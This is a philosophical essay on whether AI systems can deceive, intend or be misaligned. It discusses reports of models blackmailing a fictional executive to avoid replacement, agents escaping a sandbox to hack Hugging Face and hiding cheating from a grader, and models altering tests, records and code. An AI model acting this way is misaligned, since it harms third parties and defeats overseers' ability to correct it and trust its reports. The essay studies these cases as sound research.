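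*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, bases its definition on the theory of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own belief.
2. The receiver then does something that is reasonable given that belief.
3. This action benefits the sender, or could.

To exclude errors that happen to be useful, the survey also requires the pattern to recur and to become more likely when it is useful, but it does not require an intention.

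Deception does require a belief and a benefit, though, and both are hard to apply to machines. A stick insect benefits by surviving. The survey's examples of benefits for a model include continued use and good evaluations, which Long would say are good for the company. One answer is that training can play the role of natural selection. If misleading the raters earns reward, training will make misleading answers more common, whether or not anything matters to the model. This seems enough for deception in the biologist's sense, but by that standard deception is very widespread. The survey even counts a model that alters the tests for its own code so that the code passes, although the "receiver" may be only another program.

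A thermometer with a wrong scale may mislead everyone who looks at it, but misleading them isn't why the error persists, so the thermometer does not deceive. ELIZA is a harder case. Weizenbaum cast it as a therapist because the role suited its lack of knowledge, so its misleading appearance, like the stick insect's, was no accident. But no process of selection favoured the replies that misled people, and ELIZA had neither beliefs nor anything to gain, so it does not meet the survey's definition of deception.

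Another way to avoid questions about hidden mental states is to keep the word "intention" but define it by behaviour, as formal work on AI agents does. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the first agent does not believe it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose an enemy will attack a weak army only if it retreats, so the army holds its ground to appear strong and keep the enemy away. If a flood were certain to keep the enemy away, the army would be just as content to retreat, so by this definition it intends to prevent an attack.

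An experimenter could test an AI agent for intention in this sense by changing the rules of the game, much as Kenton and colleagues would change the ice under the mouse. A sceptic may reply that intention requires more, but would then have to say what else a human bluffer has.

None of these definitions requires the deceiver to have come up with the deception. The definition of deceit in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* explicitly allows the objective to come from outside. That seems right, since a salesman who lies to customers on his manager's orders is still lying. Deception doesn't require misalignment either. A poker program that bluffs is doing what its developers intended.

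### Is ChatGPT a bullshitter?

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that "lying" and "hallucinating" are both the wrong words for a chatbot's false statements. It calls them "bullshit", a term it takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In a passage reprinted in a Language Log post of the same title, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter may not intend to deceive us about the facts but does try to deceive us about "his enterprise". For example, a dinner guest who holds forth about wine may want people to think he is informing them when he is only trying to impress them.

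Hicks and colleagues call text "soft" bullshit if its producer has no concern for truth, even if the producer does not intend to mislead anyone. "Hard" bullshit requires the producer to try to deceive people about what it is doing. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind and suggest, more controversially, that it produces the hard kind too. They write that such programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth", and that their designers built them to produce text that looks as if it aims at truth.

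The weaker charge, soft bullshit, may be too easy to prove. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, so even an accurate one would produce soft bullshit. Hicks and colleagues could exclude it by saying that only things that could care about truth can be indifferent to it, but this would also exclude ChatGPT if it cannot care about truth. They would do better to say that only things that produce statements can bullshit, though they would then need to explain why a station sign doesn't bullshit. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. Someone who thinks "ChatGPT lied" is a category error should probably think the same of "ChatGPT is bullshitting", at least in Frankfurt's original sense.

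Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, makes the charge easier to test. On her account, a language model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Suitable guardrails can prevent this, so some models may bullshit more than others. Even if a model cares about nothing, when it looks up a date and corrects its draft, it is checking the truth of its answer, which ELIZA never did.

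The stronger charge depends on inferring an intention from a design. The maker of a wax apple designs it to look edible, but the apple isn't trying to fool anyone. If a company designs a chatbot to seem more concerned with truth than it is, the company seems to be the one trying to deceive. Hicks and colleagues could answer that by "intention" they just mean having such a function. But a thermostat also has a function, so they would have to accept that it intends to warm the room, which is a surprising result for an argument that many AI sceptics have welcomed.

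### Choosing, having reasons and free will

*When you talk to your pet brick does it talk back*, an article from the policy institute CEPA, says that "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions", and describes intent as a machine "independently deciding to take an action to serve its own interests". This definition is too demanding. A caretaker who mends a boiler at his manager's request intends to mend it, although it wasn't his idea and he may not care whether the office is warm. The definition is closer to one of volition, and it combines several abilities that a machine might have separately.

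Choosing among options is the least demanding of these. A thermostat has two outputs but doesn't compare them, while a chess program compares moves by working out where they lead. A language model that considers an electric heater, finds that the building doesn't allow one and writes to the caretaker instead also seems to choose, at least in this modest sense.

When software draws a model's next word at random from the model's probabilities, the draw adds no choice of the model's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and print only "DONE", and later asks what the number was. Suppose the software always takes the most likely word until that last question, then draws at random. Every run is identical up to that point. If one run ends with 3 and another with 7, neither number was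 the model's secret choice at the start, even if the model prints a detailed explanation of why it picked it. The game shows that a model's report of an earlier choice can be false, but not that a model never chooses, since a model can write down its options and compare them before it acts.

In a weak sense, the caretaker acts on his own reasons because his beliefs and aims lead him to the boiler. In a stronger sense, the reasons are his own only if he can step back and decide whether he wants to be moved by them. Frankfurt thought this ability was essential to being a person. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. Ward argues that this kind of reflection can lead someone to change their own goals, and in 2025 knew of no research that had tested any AI system for it. A test would have to show that a model's criticism of its own goals changed what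 it later pursued, since a model can easily write such criticism.

Free will might seem to be the hardest of all for a machine. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks it is less far-fetched than people expect. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
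- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains control with the example of raising his arm to vote in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", and he would have raised it again if he had the same intention in similar circumstances. A detailed description of his brain would be far too specific to explain this, because many slightly different brain states would have led to the same vote.

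The second condition seems to exclude computers, since each exact state of a deterministic program allows only one next state. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose we know only that a model has to warm an office and believes the boiler is down. Many exact states of the computer fit this description. Some lead it to look for a heater, and others lead it to write to the caretaker. At the level of beliefs and goals, both actions are possible, and List thinks this is also the level that matters for human choices. He also doesn't think a free choice has to be unpredictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it.

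List attributes free will to a system only where describing it as a choosing agent explains it better than any other description. He intends this to exclude thermostats and simple chess programs. We can explain a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning choice, but he thinks other explanations may be impractical for a sufficiently complex AI system. He also considers the philosopher Sven Nyholm's objection that machines do not act on their own because people start and supervise what they do. In response, List compares a machine waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, and imagines a drone that guards a coast for long periods and deals with threats nobody had specified in advance.

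Some sceptics deny that anyone has free will, because everything we do follows from the laws of nature. If they are right, lacking free will does not distinguish machines from us. A more serious problem for List is where an agent's desires come from. Suppose someone secretly hypnotizes an honest bank clerk, and she wakes up with a strong desire to rob her own bank. She considers several plans, picks the best and carries it out, which she would not have done without the desire. She meets all three of List's conditions, yet most people would hesitate to say that she robbed the bank of her own free will. Language models are in a similar position, because developers train goals into them and a user can sometimes give them new ones in a paragraph.

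List is right that free will can't require control over everything that formed one's character, because no human has ever had that, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Everyone's desires have causes. The problem in the clerk's case is that the hypnotist bypassed her ability to question the new desire. If so, free will also requires something like the reflection that Ward describes. List allows that his conditions may need fine-tuning, but this would be a large change, because it replaces a condition that some AI systems may already meet with one that nobody has shown any of them to meet.

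But the clerk did *intend* to rob the bank. So proving that a language model lacks free will doesn't prove that it lacks intentions, or that it can't deceive anyone.

The table applies the definitions above to the four machines. For the first three, only the verdicts on misalignment and on whether ELIZA deceives depend on which definition is used.

| Machine | Is it misaligned? | Does it deceive? | Does it have volition? |
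|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer with a wrong scale | Depends on the definition: yes if unintended behaviour is enough, no if it takes an unintended goal | No on any of these definitions | No on any of these definitions |
| Thermostat with a miswired heater | Depends on the definition, in the same way | No on any of these definitions | No on any of these definitions |
| ELIZA with a faulty template | Depends on the definition, in the same way | Depends on the definition: perhaps as a stick insect does, but no if deception takes a benefit or an intention | No on any of these definitions |
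| Language model with tools | Depends on the definition: yes whenever it behaves in unintended ways; if it takes an unintended goal, the evidence about its goals decides | Depends on the definition: yes in the biologist's sense if training has rewarded misleading answers; if it takes an intention, the evidence about its beliefs and goals decides | Depends on the definition: it can choose among options and may meet List's conditions, but nobody has shown that it reflects on its goals and revises them |

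## Two disputed cases: the blackmail tests and the Hugging Face incident

Whether a language model is misaligned or deceptive often depends on what it is aiming at, and two events have strongly influenced what the public believes about models' aims. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models playing an office assistant had blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. The main events in both cases are largely undisputed, but people disagree about whether the models *wanted* anything. Experiments could settle part of that disagreement, because some of the disputed words imply predictions that can be tested.

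### An assistant called Alex

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic described the blackmail tests in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Costa quotes at length. The model played Alex, an assistant that read a fictional company's email and had the job of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company would soon replace Alex with another system, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, was having an affair with a colleague. In many runs, the model wrote to Kyle and threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement.

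Anthropic first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was operating a computer, and then turned the scenario into a standard text so that it could test many models many times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail most often, each in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 79%.

The researchers also varied the story. In some versions, the company planned to replace Alex but had not changed its goals. In others, nobody threatened to replace Alex, but the company had turned from American interests to a more global outlook, which conflicted with Alex's job. The threat or the conflict alone was enough to produce blackmail, and so was the combination.

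Lynch and colleagues compared the models to a trusted employee who starts to work against the company's aims. They also openly said that they had got such high rates by repeatedly revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and by trying to imply that blackmail was the only way to protect the model's goals.

Many people take results like these to show that models want to survive. In a lecture in July 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server, and said that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the researchers had told the chatbot that it should achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Hinton replied that any agent clever enough to set itself subgoals will realize that it has to survive to reach the goals we give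 it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that a person fetching a coffee doesn't first make sure that nobody can stop her.

As Costa points out, a wish to survive can't explain blackmail in the versions of Anthropic's test where nobody threatens to replace Alex. The job that the prompt gave Alex could explain it. But the job less easily explains blackmail in the versions where the company's goals stayed the same, unless the model treated its own replacement as bad for the job, as Hinton would expect.

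### Did the researchers write the blackmailer?

Costa thinks that none of this comes from an aim the model has, and that the researchers wrote an agent into the story and then believed they had discovered one. In one version, Alex had just turned a 12% loss into a 15% profit. Colleagues who doubted Kyle's character had already failed to change his mind, and nobody could reach him or the chief executive before the shutdown. Costa thinks a threatening email is the natural next scene in a story with so many betrayals and so few alternatives. Costa would therefore ask how probable a particular continuation is, given a particular story, rather than say that a model "blackmails 96% of the time".

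Anyone who reads 96% as the chance that a model will blackmail its employer needs this correction. But Costa's question leaves open whether the model is an agent. We could also ask how likely a human employee in a particular office is to send a threat, and the answer wouldn't show that the employee has no aims. The fictional setting isn't entirely reassuring either. Mitchell warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

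In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare tests of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe once saw a swan and signed "water bird", which delighted researchers, but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he went through recordings and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's most famous "sentence" consisted of sixteen signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

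Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming": too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language about mental states that goes beyond the findings. The complaint about anecdotes doesn't fit the blackmail tests very well, because Anthropic ran the scenario many times and reported rates. The complaint about controls is more serious, because a model given a goal and a story that points to one way of reaching it may simply be following instructions, much as Nim followed his trainers' cues.

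They suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as other models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering shows how models handle conflicting instructions and can be explained without a fear of being shut down.

However, the comparison with apes supports a narrower conclusion than sceptics might like. Terrace concluded that Nim had no grammar, but he explained the sixteen signs by saying that Nim wanted an orange. Likewise, a simpler explanation of the blackmail might rule out a cunning plan for survival but still attribute a goal to the model, such as doing the job in its prompt.

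### Desperation and calm

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a later study of a model's internal activity during the same scenario. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then had an early version of the model play Alex. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep quiet. It grew stronger again when the model, writing out its reasoning, noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail.

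This version normally resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also produced more blackmail, but a large increase made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage.

Some of these results fit Costa's view. The emotional details in the emails seem to matter, and the model used the same pattern for Kyle's desperation as for Alex's. Because the patterns mostly reflect whichever character the model is writing about at the time, they are poor evidence of a lasting agent behind all the characters. But the experiment also shows that something inside the model, not just the text it was given, affects whether Alex makes the threat. Calling Alex "desperate" in this sense describes something researchers can measure and change, though Anthropic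 does not claim that the model feels desperate.

To find out whether the threat serves a goal, researchers could keep the gossip and the betrayals in the emails and change only whether blackmail would work. In one version, a dull technical notice could say that nobody can stop the replacement any longer. In another, Alex could ask for a review of the decision, and the emails could show that such reviews nearly always succeed. A model that was trying to prevent the replacement should drop the threat in the first version and ask for a review in the second. If it threatened Kyle about as often in every version, Costa's reading would gain support, because the drama stayed the same. Costa could reply that the notice is also part of the text and changes which continuation fits. But then Costa's account would make the same predictions as the goal explanation, and would no longer be a reason to deny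 that the model has a goal.

Blackmail has since become rare in this scenario. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom does it, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes further work on the problem. But in other simulated workplaces, Anthropic later found agents altering records and hiding a code change. Harmful behaviour in these tests therefore doesn't depend on the plot about Kyle's affair, although researchers wrote these settings too.

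### A test the agents had already passed

In July 2026, AI models left a closed environment inside OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Nobody intended this as a test of misalignment. No employee had directed the models to do it, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days. OpenAI published a report on the incident, as did METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story for general readers in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026).

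OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a problem seemed hopeless. It then gave tens of thousands of copies a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to find a secret code by attacking a practice program through one particular weakness, but perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 of the agents began exchanging messages and sent more than 70,000. Within hours, one of them worked out how to get the code for any task without doing the task.

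From then on, the agents had everything they needed to pass, because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the code was right. But the instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the code in any other way, and the agents behaved as if the grader would check for this, trying to hide the evidence and make their answers look legitimate. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, believes that the attack on Hugging Face was part of the agents' strategy to understand how they would be graded, as Salvaggio (2026) reports in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*.

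### "The agents naturally assumed"

Patel wrote that the agents assumed things, wanted things and worked things out. He also wrote that they were giddy with excitement, died, and formed three "civilizations", and he compared two of their leaders to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Anil Seth objected to all of it in a post that Marcus (2026) reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth denied that agents think, assume or want anything, and compared them to water finding its way down a slope.

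The comparison with water doesn't fit the strangest part of this case, which is that the agents went to great lengths to get past a check that did not exist. Water only flows around hills that are there. To explain what the agents did, we need something in them that represented the check, and "they assumed that there was a check" is the ordinary way of saying so. Seth's certainty that the agents are not conscious doesn't by itself rule this out.

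The philosopher Raphaël Millière accepts talk of beliefs and goals in this case, though not talk of death or civilizations. He points out that agents with a true belief about the grader would have stopped. Researchers could test this with a harmless version of the task in a properly sealed environment. Some agents would learn that the grader checks only the code, and others that it also looks for cheating. If the agents that expected no check for cheating stopped once they had the code, and the others went on trying to cover their tracks, the difference would be hard to explain without states that work as beliefs and goals. If both groups carried on in the same way, their persistence would look more like a habit left over from training.

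Højmark and colleagues have a suitable method, since they used fictional documents to change what a model had learned about its grader. The documents given to both groups should also say that OpenAI minds cheating. Otherwise, an agent that learns the grader ignores cheating might infer that OpenAI doesn't mind it and stop hiding its cheating for that reason.

Some critics of Patel's language also attribute goals to the agents. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the model "did not want to escape". In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, he says that the agents had no evil intent and were solving the kind of problem that developers had repeatedly trained them to do well on. Saying that the agents were trying to solve a problem still attributes a goal to them. It is probably a more accurate goal than escape, because an agent that wanted only to escape would have had no reason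 to disguise its answers.

Salvaggio often asks what a model is trying to do and finds the question useful. He objects to "radical intentionalists", who think a model's aims are the only explanation worth pursuing and ignore what designers built the system to do. The Hugging Face case seems to need both kinds of explanation. OpenAI's training helps to explain why the agents cooperated and why they kept working on impossible tasks. The agents' false belief about the grader explains something the training doesn't, which is why agents that already had the code put so much effort into hiding how they got it.

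Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with the research for Patel's essay, told Axios it is extremely hard to describe the incident without human terms. He compared earlier cheating by models to students looking at an answer sheet, and this incident to a whole class secretly trying to break into the teacher's office to rewrite their answers. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) quotes Henry Shevlin, who thinks too little anthropomorphism is also dangerous, because people who regard models as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are.

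*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) makes the stronger claim that treating agents as "human-like" explains nearly all of their social behaviour. The agents formed a hierarchy, worked on tasks with no immediate benefit to them, and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate. But if "human-like" fits both the agents that cooperated and the agents that refused, it doesn't help us predict which an agent will do. The explanation "this agent wants to pass and believes that a checker will fail it" is more useful because it could easily turn out to be wrong. Goedecke's best example is also specific. Saying that a chess program is trying to protect its king explains its move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers.

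Archer and Suhendra (2026) raise a different objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They call language models "plot extenders", which carry a story forward from within but can't notice that it has become absurd and question it. Agents that go to enormous trouble to cheat on a test they have already passed illustrate this well. However, Archer and Suhendra also compare models to people who thoughtlessly carry out somebody else's plans, and such people still have intentions. They lack the ability, or the willingness, to step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. That is a reason to doubt that the agents had volition in a demanding sense, but not to doubt that they were trying to pass.

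### Giddy agents

Patel's descriptions of what the agents felt are harder to defend. He wrote that one agent was "delighted", and that working on a hopeless task probably felt to the agents like a week of banging their heads against a wall. His evidence is what the agents wrote, including exclamations in capital letters and a message labelled as excited.

Anthropic's work on emotion patterns suggests that such text is an unreliable guide even to what happens inside a model. In one set of tests, the researchers gave a model coding tasks it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern rose after each failure and fell once a cheat had worked. Strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more often, but its reasoning sometimes still read as calm and methodical. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern instead, the model also cheated more, and its reasoning was full of outbursts.

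"Desperate" could therefore be a useful word for the Hugging Face agents. If researchers found that the same kind of pattern had built up as the agents failed at impossible tasks, they might be able to predict when other agents were about to cheat. They still wouldn't know whether the agents felt anything. Seth, who thinks that probably only living things are conscious, would say they didn't, and a message in capital letters doesn't refute his view. The number of times an agent has failed is at least as useful for predicting what it will do next as the description of a week of banging heads.

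### Civilizations and sacrifices

Patel replied to his critics in an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He said he would call an alien species a civilization if over a thousand of its members set up a secret channel and organized themselves like this. He argued that the behaviour makes no sense without talking about intention, motivation and collaboration, and he saw no value in refusing to do so.

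That supports using the word "intention", but it gives little support for "civilization". Once we know that 1,200 agents exchanged messages and divided up the work, calling them a civilization doesn't help us predict anything more. It may even mislead, since civilizations usually last for centuries and the group that attacked Hugging Face lasted less than a week. "Died" has a similar problem. When an agent's run ended, the network that had produced it still existed and could produce others, so it is unclear what had been lost.

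In his New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (2026), Leif Weatherby objects to language that makes models sound like villains, though not to someone saying that her dog loves her or calling a chatbot "you". Anthropic researchers had drawn a comparison between models that learn to cheat and Edmund in *King Lear*, who decides to become more wicked because others already think him base. The comparison is dramatic, but researchers can test the claim behind it, that a model which learns to cheat at one kind of task will then behave badly at others.

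"Sacrifice" is the hardest of the disputed words to classify. METR and Redwood Research found agents giving themselves up for the group, and one agent's log contained the words "Sacrifice rational". Hurley reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wants researchers to drop such language. Seth thinks an agent can't sacrifice itself because it was never alive.

But people also make sacrifices that don't involve dying, such as giving up a prize so that a friend can win it. An agent with an impossible task, or one near the end of its run, had little to give up, while an agent with a good chance of passing had more. Researchers could compare how often each kind of agent gave up its own attempt to help the others. If only agents with little to give up did so, "sacrifice" would be an exaggerated term for using an attempt that was going to fail anyway. If many agents gave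 up a good chance of passing, "sacrifice" would describe something about their behavior that "each agent wants to pass its own test" gets wrong.

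## Who has to prove what

Patel wrote that the Hugging Face agents wanted to pass their test, and Seth denied that they wanted anything. Either could have told the other to prove it. Whoever has the burden of proof must support a claim, and if they fail, the opposing claim stands or judgment is suspended. People on both sides of the debate about machine minds therefore try to shift the burden to their opponents. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes the scholar Richard Gaskins, who thought that public debate increasingly took the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

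### In court, in argument and in science

A court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so it needs a rule for cases the evidence doesn't settle. In a criminal trial, the defendant goes free unless the prosecutor proves guilt. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) points out that courts also deliberately limit what they know by refusing to hear third-hand accounts and amateur guesses about technical matters.

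The presumption of innocence doesn't require anyone to believe that the defendant is innocent. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury 2008) gives the example of Chris Fowlie, who led a campaign in New Zealand to reform the marijuana laws. Police found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge ruled the search illegal, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge, without having to conclude that the pocket had been empty. Formal debates also have rules that serve something other than truth, since an adjudicator must let a bad argument stand until the other team rebuts it.

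Dare and Kingsbury think it is a mistake to apply these rules to inquiries that aim at the truth, where "the burden of proof is on all of us alike". Their example from science is stomach ulcers, which doctors in the early 1980s believed were caused by excess acid. From 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported evidence that a bacterium was responsible, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury attribute the delay to treating the acid theory as correct until someone produced overwhelming evidence against it.

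People who propose a new theory often have more work to do, but Dare and Kingsbury say this is because supporters of the old theory have already done theirs. A sceptic who calls "machines have no intentions" the established view should therefore be able to say what established it. That is easy for ELIZA, whose script anyone can read, but much harder for language models, because the relevant experiments are recent and some favour the other side.

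*The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), by Hahn and Oaksford, observes that people in a critical discussion often want only to raise or lower their confidence in a claim, and it may not matter whether that confidence passes a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". Someone who reads the studies of o3 and its graders could come to think it somewhat more likely that the model had a goal, without reaching a verdict.

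An uneven burden of proof sometimes helps people find the truth. Taxpayers in most countries have to prove their income because they keep the records. Similarly, AI companies have the training data and can examine a network's internal activity, which outsiders often can't. This is a good reason to expect companies to produce more of the evidence, but it doesn't favour either answer to whether machines can have intentions or be misaligned.

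### "Whoever asserts must prove"

The rule that whoever asserts something must prove it doesn't settle who has to prove what, because "the agents wanted to pass" and "the agents wanted nothing" are both assertions. Some people amend the rule so that only positive claims need proof. But Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, point out that any positive claim can be restated as a negative one. For example, "some agent wanted to pass" means the same as "not every agent lacked the wish to pass". They also note that the burden clearly falls on anyone who denies that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, since historians have shown that they did, even though the denial is a negative claim.

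Pigliucci and Boudry assign the burden to whichever claim is less plausible given what is already known, and they rely on agreement among the relevant experts to judge plausibility. This works well for flying saucers, since most astronomers think visits from other planets extremely improbable. It works less well for language models, because the experts disagree and people disagree about who the experts are, since a neuroscientist, a philosopher and an engineer who trains models could each claim to be one. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign the burden by a claim's form, by how strongly people believe it or by its consequences, and concludes that none of them helps with philosophical questions.

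Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing between having reasons for a belief and giving them. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) gives the example of someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct. We wouldn't normally ask her for evidence, but we would ask anyone who contradicted her. This saves time, but she still needs a reason to believe that dinosaurs are extinct. Similarly, Seth doesn't have to argue in every post that water has no wishes. But if he believes that the Hugging Face agents had none, he needs reasons, just as Patel needs reasons for thinking they did.

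Someone who says only that she doesn't know whether the agents wanted anything has much less to prove. She may still need a reason if she thinks nobody else should have a view yet. But she can't conclude that the model didn't intend something just because nobody has shown that it did.

### Meaningless or unproven?

Sceptics sometimes say both that "the model intended to deceive her" is a category error and that researchers have never proved it. These objections conflict, because if the sentence is a category error, no evidence could support it and there is no point in asking for proof.

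Pigliucci and Boudry hold that one can reject a claim automatically only if its probability is exactly zero before any evidence, for instance because the claim is logically incoherent. Bayes' rule multiplies that starting probability, so if it is zero, no experimental result can raise it. If enough experiments would persuade a sceptic, the sceptic must have started with a probability above zero.

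Her best repair is to offer the two objections as alternatives, as lawyers do. A defendant can argue that he never made a contract and that, if he did make one, he kept it. In the same way, the sceptic can say that she thinks the sentence makes no sense and that, if she is wrong about this, nobody has shown it to be true. This is consistent, but it limits what she can ask of researchers. Suppose she is 60% confident that the sentence is meaningless, and would give it a 10% chance of being true if it does make sense. The probability she gives to its being true is then

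0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%.

If excellent experiments raise the 10% to 90%, the result is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Even perfect experiments couldn't take her past 40% unless they also changed her mind about what the words mean. So she would mislead researchers by saying she was only waiting for better evidence. Most of her doubt comes from an argument about language, and she has to make that argument herself.

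Treating the category error as a failed presupposition, as Borg's view suggests, doesn't relieve her of the burden of proof. If nobody has proved that the model has beliefs, it follows only that "the model deceived her" may be a category error, not that it is one.

### Reasons to make the attributor go first

Psychologists who study animals have argued about a similar burden of proof for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one can explain it. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and gradually learned to repeat what had let him out, but a visitor might have thought that he understood how latches work.

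The most famous warning is Clever Hans, the horse whose sums Rosenberg doubted. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof the right number of times, even when his owner was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see him. People who knew the answer unintentionally tensed slightly as the taps began and relaxed when Hans reached the right number, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed. A language model can also get its answer from the questioner, for instance when the wording of a question suggests which reply the user hopes for.

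People attribute minds to things much simpler than horses. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Only one person described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The others mostly described characters who chased, fought and hid from each other. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) mentions this study as an example of how widely people attribute minds and, like Macrine, thinks that fluent conversation encourages them to do so. McDermott's warning about wishful names suggests that researchers do this too.

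The way developers train language models gives a further reason for caution. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who were sorry, frightened or determined, so we should expect it to produce sentences like theirs whether or not it has any states like theirs. Learning from human text can't explain why a chimpanzee puts an arm round the loser of a fight. Capraro makes the general point that similar language doesn't show that similar processes produced it.

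These are good reasons to examine closely the evidence that a machine has intentions, and especially to distrust arguments that rely on what a model writes about itself. But Pfungst refuted the claims about Hans by experiment, not by saying that horses can't do arithmetic. He varied who knew the answer and what Hans could see, and Hans could have passed these tests.

### Reasons not to presume that there is no mind

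Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* distinguishes several readings of the canon. On a strong reading, psychologists should accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data. On a weaker one, they should not accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower, but they need not accept the lower one either. Fitzpatrick rejects even the weaker reading, because it guards only against accepting higher explanations too readily. Psychologists can also accept lower explanations without enough evidence, as many did for much of the twentieth century when they took it for granted that simple conditioning explained everything animals do.

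Accepting a lower explanation can also stop people from looking further. Before the zoologist Karl von Frisch showed that honeybees dance to tell each other where to find food, people could suppose that bees merely followed the scent of those returning to the hive. Von Frisch took decades to establish otherwise, and Fitzpatrick suspects that he might never have done so if he had started by accepting the lowest explanation available.

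Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule that applies in both directions: endorse no explanation over a rival unless the evidence favours it. He quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought the only "prophylactic" we need against such errors is "empiricism". By this rule, we shouldn't prefer "the agents were continuing a familiar kind of story" to "the agents believed that a checker would fail them" just because it sounds less ambitious. Each needs evidence that the other can't explain as well.

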